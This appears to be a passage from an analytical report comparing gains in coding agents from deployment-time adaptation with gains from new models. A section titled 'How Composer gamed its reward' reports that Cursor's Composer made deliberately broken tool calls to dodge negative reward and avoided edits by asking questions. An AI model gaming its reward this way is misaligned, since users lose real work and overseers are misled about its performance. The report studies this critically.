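| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| Gain from the newer model | 7.1 | 9.1 | |

Of the total gain of 18.7 points, the newer model accounts for 8.1 and the extra hours for 10.6, averaged over both orders of making the changes. The interaction is +2.0 points, so GPT-5.5 gained more from the extra hours than GPT-5.4 did.

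The split depends on the starting time. If we measure from hour 4 instead of hour 2, the model accounts for 8.6 points and the extra hours for only 5.8, because much of the improvement has already happened by then. The figures therefore don't support a general claim that working time matters more than the model. The newer model also saved time, since GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher after two hours than GPT-5.4 did after six. OpenAI released the two models only seven weeks apart.

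ByteDance has published scores over time for 51 of the tasks, 12 of them in software engineering. On those 12, the model accounts for 8.9 points and the ten extra hours for 11.6, so coding looks much like the whole benchmark. The interaction, which is positive if GPT-5.5 gains more from the extra hours than GPT-5.4, is +2.8 points with a standard error of about 3, so it can't be distinguished from zero. On all 51 tasks it is +2.7 with a standard error of about 1.3, which makes a positive interaction likely on the points scale. It nearly disappears on the logit scale, where the extra hours raise the full benchmark's scores by 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and 0.48 for GPT-5.5.

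Problems with OpenAI's service may have enlarged the interaction. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 had many more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. Between hours 2 and 6, GPT-5.5 gained 0.9 points more than GPT-5.4. The remaining 1.1 points of the interaction arose after hour 6, when GPT-5.4 was losing more working time to interruptions.

The two averages also cover slightly different tasks, because each leaves out the tasks where that model had no valid run. GPT-5.5 has no result on three mathematics tasks where GPT-5.4 did well, and GPT-5.4 has none on five other tasks. Counting only the tasks with results from both models raises GPT-5.5's lead at 12 hours from 9.1 points to about 9.5. Codex may also have changed between the runs.

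More fundamentally, the "extra hours" column does not measure adaptation as this report defines it, because some of those 10.6 points could come from repeated tries, as the restart test shows for Opus 4.8, and the agent keeps nothing for the next task.

### Whether newer models learn faster

Zhu and colleagues also claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They define learning speed as the points gained in the first two hours, averaged over 18 tasks. They chose tasks on which all the models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points, so that newer models wouldn't have a head start. The tested models were released between September 2025 and May 2026, according to ByteDance Seed's announcement, also titled *EdgeBench* (2026). The announcement describes the growth in learning speed more cautiously, as approaching a doubling every three months.

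The trend estimate comes from plotting the logarithm of each model's gain against its release date and fitting a straight line to the models that were among the two fastest learners when they came out. Only a few releases from a nine-month period determine the slope. Learning speed increased about eightfold in the 221 days from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5. It therefore doubled about every 74 days, faster than the three-month doubling time given by the line.

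Growth rates like this are sensitive to errors in the smallest measured gain. Suppose GPT-5-Codex was measured as gaining 3 points and GPT-5.5 as gaining 24. If GPT-5-Codex's true gain was 1.5 points, the increase would be sixteenfold and the doubling time would be 55 days. If its true gain was 4.5 points, the increase would be about fivefold and the doubling time would be 92 days.

The full benchmark suggests slower growth. If learning speed doubled every three months, GPT-5.5, released seven weeks after GPT-5.4, should learn about 1.45 times as fast. Between hours 2 and 12, it gained only 1.2 times as many points, even though GPT-5.4 had service problems. The two measures aren't equivalent, because the doubling estimate covers the first two hours of selected tasks and this comparison covers later hours of all tasks. But applying the three-month doubling to all learning by all agents would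 go well beyond the evidence.

It is also unclear how much of the trend comes from learning. A better programmer can write a stronger second version without using the feedback any better. This is possible even when older and newer models make similar first attempts, because a first submission may be only a rough draft. Zhu and colleagues found that a larger share of later models' submissions were improvements, while the number of submissions rose for some model families and not for others. The trend is therefore probably not just a result of more attempts, but greater skill would produce the same pattern. Running the restart test on each generation would show whether the benefit of experience has increased.

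If the trend does reflect learning, new models increase how much agents can gain from adaptation. An agent that learns more from the same feedback has better lessons to save, and that improvement may come from the company that trained the model rather than from the agent's owner.

This differs from several experiments with harnesses, written skills and memory, where the stronger model tended to gain less. Both results could hold if adaptation helps in more than one way. A model that already tests its fixes well gains less from a note explaining how, but a stronger model can learn more from a judge's report on an unfamiliar problem because it interprets the report better. However, EdgeBench shows this second effect only within tasks. In Continual Learning Bench, where experience carried over between tasks, Opus 4.7 gained less from its history than Sonnet 4.6.

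### Other tests of the same idea

*EdgeBench* appeared in July 2026, and there is still little independent evidence. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of agents that hire and manage other agents, ran 49 EdgeBench tasks four times at each of four budgets and fitted the same type of curve to the average scores from these 784 runs. The best-performing organisation overtook a single agent after about 0.4 hours, both in the data and on the fitted curves, although the final differences were small. These results show that the curve is useful for comparing other agent setups. They don't test the learning-speed trend, because the study compared ways of organising agents rather than successive models.

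In early experiments with EBR-bench, Epoch AI found much less improvement and little evidence that models learned from experience. The benchmark has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game, while taking notes. An experienced person needs two to four hours for one playthrough of the section tested and may need dozens to master the game.

The difference may lie in what the agent can keep. In EdgeBench, a half-finished program remains in the folder, and every repair starts from the best version so far. A new game starts from the beginning, so a model can benefit from earlier games only through the lessons it wrote down. A coding agent is in a similar position to the game-playing model when it moves on to a bug unrelated to the code it just changed.

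## What products in use show

Companies that sell coding agents can observe whether developers keep the agent's work, which benchmarks don't measure. Several have published results from agents that learn during use, mostly in short posts that leave out sample sizes. In these results, memory and small weight updates help users by a few per cent. It is much harder to find out how that compares with the help from a new model, because in a working product the model, the harness, the users' skill and the tasks all change at the same time.

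### GitHub Copilot's shared memory

GitHub's Copilot keeps a memory for each repository, and several agents share it, including one that writes code and one that reviews it. Tiferet Gazit of GitHub gives the example of a project that records the same version number in three files. A developer updates all three in a pull request, a proposed set of changes for teammates to review and merge. The reviewing agent notices the pattern and calls a tool that stores a memory with four parts: a subject, the fact that the numbers must match, citations to the three lines of code, and a reason to remember it. If somebody later updates only one file, the agent can point out the other two.

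At the start of a session, the harness puts the repository's most recent memories in the prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before using a memory. The model can store a corrected version if the code contradicts a memory, or store the memory again with a new date if it is correct and useful. Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation, but the timer may restart when an agent checks and uses one. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the agent to forget a memory only downvotes it, and users have to delete it in the settings to remove it permanently.

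Checking citations protects against memories from abandoned branches, because the cited code won't be there. GitHub also planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines, and reports that the agents caught them in every test case. Those errors were easier to catch than a memory that becomes false when code outside the cited lines changes.

GitHub measured the effect of memory with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product at the same time. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. Feedback on the reviewing agent's comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. GitHub gives *p*-values below 0.00001 but no sample sizes, test duration or model names. If all observations were independent, values that small would require at least roughly 900 pull requests per group in the first test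 and 18,000 rated comments per group in the second. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, although pull requests from one repository aren't independent, and GitHub doesn't say whether it assigned memory by user, repository or task.

The 7-point gain is larger than most effects of memory on coding benchmarks. One likely reason is that memory helps the agent follow a project's conventions, which affect a developer's decision to merge more than they affect the results of a benchmark's hidden tests. But a merge doesn't prove that the code is correct, since the reviewer may have missed a fault.

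### Claude Code and Snowflake's agent

Claude Code stores its automatic notes in a file called MEMORY.md. The feature is on by default, and users can turn it off with a command, a settings file or an environment variable, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks*. Anthropic recommends the feature partly for project context that the model can't work out from the code, which matches Gloaguen and colleagues' advice on instruction files. Anthropic's documentation gives no figure for how much the notes help, although a test like GitHub's would be simple to run because the notes can already be turned off.

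Snowflake, a data company, reports a much larger gain for its own coding agent in *ArcticMem* (2026). The agent's memory indexes instruction files written by users and extracts lessons from successful sessions. With this memory, the pass rate on seven internal benchmark tasks rose from 47% to 73%. It improved on five tasks and stayed level or fell slightly on the other two. On one task, analysing what customers buy together, it rose from 33% to 87%. If all seven tasks count equally, that task accounts for almost 8 of the 26 points gained.

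Snowflake chose the tasks in this test, so the results are weak evidence of how often customers would benefit. The overall figures also combine the two kinds of memory, so they don't show how much the agent gained from its own work.

### Rules made from review comments

A team can also turn its corrections into written rules. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a four-week deployment by one team on a platform of more than 35 services. When a reviewer pointed out a mistake that could recur, an engineer added a rule to an instruction file that every agent loaded at the start of a session. For example, after a reviewer noticed that an agent had closed a network connection that another part of the program was supposed to manage, an engineer added a rule against closing such connections.

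The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18, plus more than 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist. The paper tracked nine kinds of error over 11 recorded sessions and found that none recurred once the relevant rule was in place. It counts 74 "session-exposures", each of which is one session after one rule was introduced.

The team had no control group and didn't compare agents with and without the rules on the same tasks. They acknowledge this and call the result observational. It is therefore unclear how often the errors would have recurred without the rules. If an agent without the rule would have made a given mistake in 2% of sessions, the chance of seeing none in 74 independent exposures would be 22%. Some sessions also involved investigating incidents or reviewing code, so the agent may have had no chance to make a particular mistake.

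The paper claims that the rules shifted reviewers' focus from mechanical errors to design. In 36 reviewed pull requests, 14% of comments concerned mechanical correctness or style and 66% concerned architecture, interfaces or performance. The paper has no earlier set of reviews to compare these figures with, so they don't show whether reviewers' focus shifted. According to the abstract, all the rules came from review feedback, but the analysis attributes only 39% of the 18 behavioural rules to human reviewers.

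The study does show that the method is practical. The whole memory was about 6,250 tokens, and agents in two different interfaces could use the same file. The team found one conflict, between a rule to close every resource after use and the rule about shared connections, and resolved it by narrowing the older rule.

### Updating weights from users' reactions

Cursor has published the most detailed account of changing a model's weights during use. The company started with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Tab is simpler than a coding agent, but it handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers immediately accept or ignore each suggestion.

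Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how to turn those reactions into a reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

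This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns when to show nothing. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size.

Training then changes the weights *θ* in the direction that increases the average reward *J*:

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*)]

Here *π* is the probability that the model makes suggestion *a* when the user's code is in state *s*, and *R* is the resulting reward. An update makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average E must be taken over suggestions from the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new weights and collect new user reactions. For Tab, each round of deployment and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

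The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Interrupting users less is a different kind of improvement from solving harder problems.

Composer goes through similar five-hour rounds, and the tests that each checkpoint must pass include CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. Jackson and colleagues report these A/B results for Composer 1.5:

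| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that remain in the code | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The post gives no sample size, error range or test duration, so it's unclear how many rounds of training produced these gains, and the gains can't be converted to a weekly or monthly rate. Cursor also released separately trained successors, such as Composer 2.5, while developing this process.

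Other developers have built parts of the same process. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software that collects accepted and rejected suggestions, trains on them, and uses an A/B test to decide whether to deploy the result. GitHub uses reinforcement learning to train a custom model for its edit suggestions, but has released it in major updates, which count here as successor models.

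### How Composer gamed its reward

A model trained on users' reactions may learn to earn the reward without doing what users want. Composer did this in at least two ways. In one, Cursor originally discarded training examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including those calls as bad examples.

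Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward led Composer back to editing. The number of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

In the A/B results, an agent that avoids difficult edits could increase the share of its edits that remain in the code while completing less of the user's work. A company that reports this share should also report how many edits the agent made and how many requests it completed. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated environment, but they acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more places to find such loopholes.

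### Three harness changes that looked like a worse model

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product and says that the API, which other software uses to access the models, was unaffected.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
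| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that repeatedly removed earlier reasoning from the context | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. When a user returned after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to remove old reasoning from the context once. Instead, it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made earlier edits. Users saw the model forget things and repeat itself. They also reached their usage limits faster. Anthropic thinks this happened because the changed prompts no longer matched the cached ones.

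Anthropic had tested the instruction about short messages for several weeks without finding a regression. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop that small is hard to detect, and the three changes reached different users at different times. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were also using different builds from the public. Stella Laurenzo, who is outside the company, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with her findings but doesn't confirm all of them.

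The episode is good evidence that harness changes can make a product worse while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic introduced the harmful instruction on the day it released Opus 4.7, after spending weeks tuning Claude Code for that model. A before-and-after comparison of a team's results from early April and 17 April would therefore have combined the effects of a new model, a newly tuned harness and a harmful instruction, without separating them.

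A new model can also help developers fix the harness. Anthropic asked its models to review the code changes that had introduced the bug. Given all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Even with detailed data from one company, researchers couldn't separate the effect of new models from the effect of longer use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The average number of pull requests opened by each active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

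He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes stable differences between people and changes that affect everyone. Their main model was roughly

log(*y*ᵢₜ) = *α*ᵢ + *μ*ₜ + *β*₁ Adoptedᵢₜ + *β* log(1 + Useᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where *y* is developer *i*'s pull requests in month *t*, *α* is that developer's usual level, *μ* is the effect of the month, and Use is the number of lines AI had written for the developer by the previous month. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. Together with accumulated use, it predicted a 1.46-fold increase at the usage level of April 2026.

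When the researchers replaced the two AI terms with a single average effect of adoption, the estimate ranged from about 14% to 42% depending on the estimator, and the results from two of the more cautious estimators were not significant at the usual 5% level. In the comparison group, 36 of the 113 developers had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as made by AI, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

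They then added a step at each new Claude model's release to test whether output rose. As a check, they tested a false release date in August 2025, when no new model appeared.

| Date tested | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +85% |
| False release in August 2025 | −21% |

An 85% jump from one model is implausible, and the estimated effect of the false release was larger than that of two real ones. He and colleagues conclude that the method was detecting changes over the calendar year, and make no claim about individual models. Their data didn't record which model each developer used. Even if it had, the effect of a new model would be hard to separate from the effect of heavier use, because developers changed models over several months while also using AI more.

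The remaining term, accumulated use, doesn't measure adaptation by the agent. A developer who has used AI for nine months may write better requests, choose more suitable tasks and spend more on tokens. Claude Code spending per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same period, the company replaced Cursor with Claude Code, whose harness kept changing. Productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, so high output may also cause high use.

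The monthly controls also do not remove the effect of better models. They remove changes that affect everyone equally, but a better model helps only the people who use it, and probably helps heavy users most. Part of its benefit will therefore appear in the coefficients for adoption and accumulated use. For example, someone who started in July 2025 reached nine months of use in April 2026, after all three model releases.

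The number of pull requests is also a limited measure of output. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise. But the data don't measure the value of the added code, and longer code may just be more verbose. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The study therefore supports the claim that adopting AI and continuing to use it raised activity at this company, but it can't determine how much of the increase came from models, harnesses, memory or the developers' own learning.

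### When users change the tasks

An agent's success rate can fall while the agent improves, because users give a better agent harder work. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and 20% of its tasks are hard. Its overall success rate is 82%. A year later it completes 95% of easy tasks and 65% of hard ones, but 60% of its tasks are now hard, so its overall rate is 77%. A company that looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the agent had got worse.

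The choice of projects has a similar effect. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain wasn't statistically significant. If a company starts more new projects in the year it adopts a new model, its average may rise even if the model is no better.

### Withholding memory or freezing a model at random

A developer of coding agents could separate these causes with a randomized experiment. When a new model comes out, the developer could keep some randomly chosen users on the old one for a few months and turn memory off for a random half of each model's users. All four groups would work during the same period, with the same mix of skill and tasks on average. The results would fill the four-score grid with data from real work and show whether memory helps the new model less than the old one.

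GitHub has already run half of this experiment by comparing users with and without memory. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announces that administrators can also turn off shared memory for a whole repository. Assigning whole repositories to have memory on or off is better than assigning individual users, because teammates share the stored facts and read one another's code. But the switch stops an agent from both storing and reading facts. If it stopped only the reading, GitHub could later give the stored facts to the new model and measure carry-over directly.

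Cursor could do something similar for weight updates by keeping a random group of users on one Composer checkpoint for three months while everyone else received the regular updates. The difference between the groups over time would show whether many small gains add up or level off. Both groups would need the same harness updates.

Such a test would need many pull requests. With a merge rate around 85%, detecting a 2-point effect of memory takes about 5,000 independent pull requests per arm, and detecting a 2-point interaction between memory and model takes about 10,000 in each of the four groups. Pull requests from the same repository resemble one another, so the test would need even more. With 20 from each repository and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the interaction test would need about 29,000 per group, or 116,000 in total. That is well over half of the pull requests that He and colleagues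 collected in 28 months. A single company would struggle to run the test on its own developers, but GitHub, Anthropic or Cursor could run it on their customers.

Even with random assignment, users with the better agent may soon give it harder tasks, so the company should also compare the groups on tasks written before the assignment. A model frozen for the test might also perform worse because engineers had tuned the harness for its successor. Anthropic now applies model-specific changes only to the models they target, which reduces that risk but means that each model runs with slightly different instructions. The test would then measure the combined effect of a model and its tuning.

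## What a forecast of the crossover needs

The crossover is the point at which adaptation during deployment adds more to a coding agent in a given period than new models do. A randomised test with four groups would measure how much each adds for one pair of models over a few months. To forecast the crossover, forecasters also need to know how soon adaptation levels off, how much of it survives a model upgrade, and whether either of these changes as models improve. They also need to define "adds more", because reasonable definitions can give opposite answers for the same agent.

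### Three meanings of crossover

A company tracking its own product would probably compare the improvement between two model releases with the jump on release day. If the resolve rate rises 3 points over a quarter and the next model then adds 1 point, adaptation seems to have overtaken new models.

A long-range forecast requires knowing what keeps scores rising year after year. One way to work this out is to consider what would happen if new models stopped arriving, and then what would happen if adaptation stopped. If scores would level off without new models but keep rising without adaptation, then long-run growth comes from models, however much adaptation adds between releases.

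A single team has a more practical choice between keeping an agent that has learned its project and switching to the best available agent, which knows nothing about the project. The adapted agent could be the better choice at thousands of companies without adaptation raising the best score that any agent achieves, because notes about one shop's delivery dates don't help anyone else.

### A simple projection model

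A small model shows how these meanings come apart. It treats adaptation as a stock of points, *A*, on top of the score that the model would get without any. It has five inputs:

- *m* is the number of points a successor adds when neither model has any adaptation.
- *n* is the number of months between releases.
- *C* is the ceiling, the most that adaptation can add to a given model.
- *r* is the speed of approach, the share of the remaining gap (*C* − *A*) that adaptation closes each month.
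- *k* is the carry-over, the share of the stock that survives a release.

Each month, *A* grows by *r*(*C* − *A*). At each release, the score gains *m* points and *A* falls to *kA*.

Suppose a release every quarter adds 4 points, adaptation can add at most 8, it closes a quarter of the remaining gap each month, and half of it is lost at each release. An agent that starts at 50% with no adaptation develops like this:

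| Quarter | Score at the start | Gain from adaptation | Score before the release | Net rise at the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 4.6 | 54.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 60.8 | 3.0 | 63.8 | 1.1 |
| Long run | – | 2.9 | – | 1.1 |

In the long run, the gain from adaptation in each cycle is

*G* = (1 − *k*) *C* (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *k* *q*ⁿ), where *q* = 1 − *r*.

With these numbers, *G* is 2.9 points. The stock rises from 2.9 to 5.9 points during each quarter, and the next release halves it again. The release adds 4 points but removes 2.9 from the stock, so users see a net rise of only 1.1. A company going by its own records would credit adaptation with almost three quarters of its progress.

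Yet all the long-run growth comes from models. The score rises by 4 points a quarter, the same as it would without adaptation, because the 2.9 points that adaptation adds each quarter only replace those lost at the last release. Adaptation is still worth having because it keeps the agent 2.9 to 5.9 points above an unadapted one, which equals about two to four months of model progress at this pace.

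### How the answer changes with the inputs

| Change to the example | Gain from adaptation between releases | Net rise at a release | Long-run growth per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Nothing carries over | 4.6 | −0.6 | 4.0 |
| Everything carries over | Falls to 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A release every six months, still adding 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Releases stop | 5.1 in total | – | Falls to 0 |

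With complete carry-over, the stock climbs to 8 points and stays there. Adaptation then adds nothing between releases, even though the agent is better every month than in the original example. If nothing carries over, adaptation appears to add the most, because the agent has to relearn everything each quarter. Comparing gains between releases therefore gives adaptation more credit when more of it is lost. In this example, adaptation appears to contribute more than new models whenever less than about 69% of it survives a release.

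If model releases stop, adaptation becomes the only source of improvement, so the crossover happens by definition. This kind of crossover would mean that progress was ending, because the agent gains 2.9 points in the first quarter after the last release, 1.2 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

Adaptation can contribute to long-run growth only if its ceiling keeps rising. Suppose each release raises the ceiling by 1 point, perhaps because newer models make better use of notes. Growth then increases to 4.7 points a quarter, of which adaptation supplies 0.7. To match the models' 4 points, the ceiling would have to rise by about 5.5 points per release. Even then, how to divide the credit would be debatable, because the new model raised the ceiling and the split depends on which change is counted first. If better learning methods raised the ceiling while the model stayed the same, the gain would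 clearly be due to adaptation.

How much adaptation carries over to a new model matters most to a team choosing between agents. Suppose a team's old model has all 8 points of adaptation, and a new model with no adaptation would score 4 points lower. If nothing carries over, the team needs about 2.4 months after switching to regain its old score, which leaves less than three weeks before the next quarterly release. If half carries over, the new model matches the old one on the day the team switches.

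Resolve rates can't rise by 4 points a quarter forever, so a real forecast would use logits or a time horizon instead. The model also leaves out that notes become outdated between releases and that adaptation doesn't always improve an agent steadily.

### How much survives an upgrade

Carry-over is the gain from adaptation on the newer model divided by the gain on the older one, and it can be calculated from a grid of four scores. It is below 100% when the interaction is negative. In the grids already described, carry-over was 72% for SWE-agent's extra tools between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, 76% for expert-written skills between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and 97% for Claude Code's advantage over mini-SWE-agent between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Each shortfall from 100% could be due entirely to chance, and none of the three comparisons tested memory that an agent had written itself.

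The most direct study of memory is by Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*. They created 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so an agent without memory could not answer them. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote notes on the histories. Each model then answered the questions using its own notes and using the other's:

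| | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Goyal and Ray measure "retained performance after swap", which is the new model's score with inherited notes divided by its score with its own notes. For a switch from Llama to Qwen, that is 33.9 / 47.2, or 72%. In this report, carry-over is the score after the switch divided by the score before it, with the same notes, which gives 33.9 / 37.6, or 90%. For a switch from Qwen to Llama, retained performance is 126% and carry-over is 101%.

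The measures differ because, after the switch to Qwen, the agent loses little of what it had but does much worse than it would have if Qwen had written the notes. Goyal and Ray trace about 80% of the errors with notes to the writing stage, where the model left out or garbled facts. A forecast that uses retained performance as its carry-over share would therefore count as losses some gains the agent never had.

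Storage format also mattered. When the models recorded facts in a fixed structure of subject, relation and value, scores changed by about 0.1 points or less after a switch. Goyal and Ray designed that structure for these questions, so the result shows what is possible more than what to expect in a messy software project. Changing the search system can also do damage. After the embedding model was upgraded, reprocessing the whole memory raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while reprocessing half raised it by only 5.0.

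A team that keeps its original records can rebuild an agent's memory after a model upgrade. Qwen restored at least 90% of the accuracy of fresh notes for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama restored none because every attempt hit its output limit. Rewriting the old notes without the records never worked. If rebuilding works for coding agents too, adaptation lost in an upgrade could return within hours instead of months. The projection model would then need a second, faster speed of approach for lessons the agent had already learned.

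These were small models from different companies, so the switch was not really an upgrade, and the histories did not involve code. The evidence from coding agents is mixed.

*Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) used the model GLM-5.2 to develop a set of skills from recorded coding sessions, then tested those skills, unchanged, on two other models. GPT-5.5 gained 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.3 on DeepSWE, and Opus 4.8 gained 1.6 and 1.8. GLM-5.2 itself gained 1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, so the benefit seems to have carried over well, although identical runs can differ by as much as most of these gains.

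The harness that Lin and colleagues optimised with GPT-5.4 gave less consistent results. On models from three other companies, its gain was between 70% and 138% of the original. On GPT-5.4 itself with a different reasoning setting, its gain was only 32% of the original. Changing a model's settings can therefore reduce the gain more than switching to another model does.

Average gains from adaptation can hide large differences between types of work. In a study outside programming, *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave agents written procedures drawn from other models' failures. A 14-billion-parameter customer-service agent gained an average of 7.5 points from procedures based on its own runs and 7.0 from procedures based on a smaller model's runs. But on airline requests, the smaller model's procedures added 16.3 points, compared with 11.9 from the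 agent's own, and on retail requests they added only 1.7, compared with 8.3. Across 135 combinations of source, model and type of work, only one benefit remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

*XferAgent* (2026) found that a memory method that helps a weaker model can hurt a stronger one. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the memory method AgentKB raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 1.3 points. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with AgentKB, and with every other established method tested, than with no memory. The paper's own method raised Luna's accuracy by 4.0 points, so the stronger model could still benefit from a suitable memory.

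### The ceiling and the speed of approach

Nobody has followed one coding agent's adaptation for long enough to see where it levels off. Results from automatic optimisers are a rough substitute for that evidence. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used separate sets of tasks for editing the harness, choosing the best version and testing it. Its optimiser raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the test set of recent GitHub issues from 34.0% to 42.3%. This 8.3-point gain is close to the 8-point ceiling in the invented example, but a different optimiser or more rounds might have produced a larger one.

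Improvement in their experiments also wasn't steady. An existing optimiser, Meta Harness, reached 39.2% with the version chosen after its fourth round but fell to 35.8% by the sixth. When the optimiser could also rewrite its own tools and instructions, it found nothing better than the starting harness until it could test edits before submitting them, and then it reached 41.1%. Better learning methods can thus raise the apparent ceiling while the agent's model stays the same.

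The ceiling also depends on the starting point. *TransHarness* (2026) cites an experiment in which an optimised version of a simple harness still did worse than OpenCode, a mature harness, with the same model. Part of an optimiser's gain may therefore come from adding features that good harnesses already have. *TransHarness* also finds that optimisation that improves results on the tasks it used can worsen them on a new benchmark, so a ceiling measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

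The fitted ceiling and midpoint in *EdgeBench* describe learning over hours within one task. They can't be used as values for *C* and *r*, which describe what an agent keeps over months of different tasks.

### What is known about each input

| Input | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Points added by a successor | About 2 points a month on SWE-bench Verified, and 7 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on SWE Atlas | Results on private, unsaturated tasks with the same reasoning settings |
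| Time between releases | Two to three months for recent Opus models | A forecast of whether that pace will continue |
| Ceiling on adaptation | Gains of about 8 points from optimised harnesses, and 12 on software tasks from expert-written skills | One agent followed until its gains level off |
| Speed of approach | No clear rise over 35 Qwen Code releases, and gains within a few rounds for optimisers | Scores by week or month during real use |
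| Carry-over | 72% to 97% in three pairs of successive models, and 32% to 138% for one optimised harness moved to other models or reasoning settings | Memory built up over months, tested on a direct successor |
| Change in the ceiling with each model | Mostly smaller gains for stronger models, but larger gains within long tasks | The same four-score test over several generations |
| Loss between releases | Examples of outdated notes that made agents write worse code | The rate at which a project's notes lose their value |

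The most important missing evidence is repeated tests on successive models. One grid of four scores gives only one carry-over figure and one interaction, both with large errors. Four or five such grids in a row, with the same tasks and the same rules for building memory, would show whether the ceiling is rising, falling or staying the same. They would also show whether adaptation survives two upgrades as well as it survives one.

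Measuring how much adaptation carries over to a new model needs a separate experiment. Before an upgrade, a developer could save an agent's notes, harness and original session records, then test the new model with no notes, with the old notes, and with notes rebuilt from the records. Comparing the last two results would distinguish lessons the new model can't use from lessons the old model recorded badly.

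### Whether agents need to learn on the job

Forecasters disagree partly because they expect different things from continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, regards it as the main ability current models lack. He argues that most jobs require hundreds of small skills specific to a company or a person, and that an AI developer can't build a training programme for each one. One of his examples is recognising a type of immune cell on slides prepared in one laboratory's own way. A person learns this from a few corrections.

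Patel expects continual learning to be the main source of improvement once AI can do what people do. Copies of a model would learn in different jobs and merge what they had learned. But he also expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand agents in a profession would learn far more per agent than the next thousand. In the projection model's terms, he thinks the ceiling is low now and will rise greatly, but that improvement will still level off at each ceiling.

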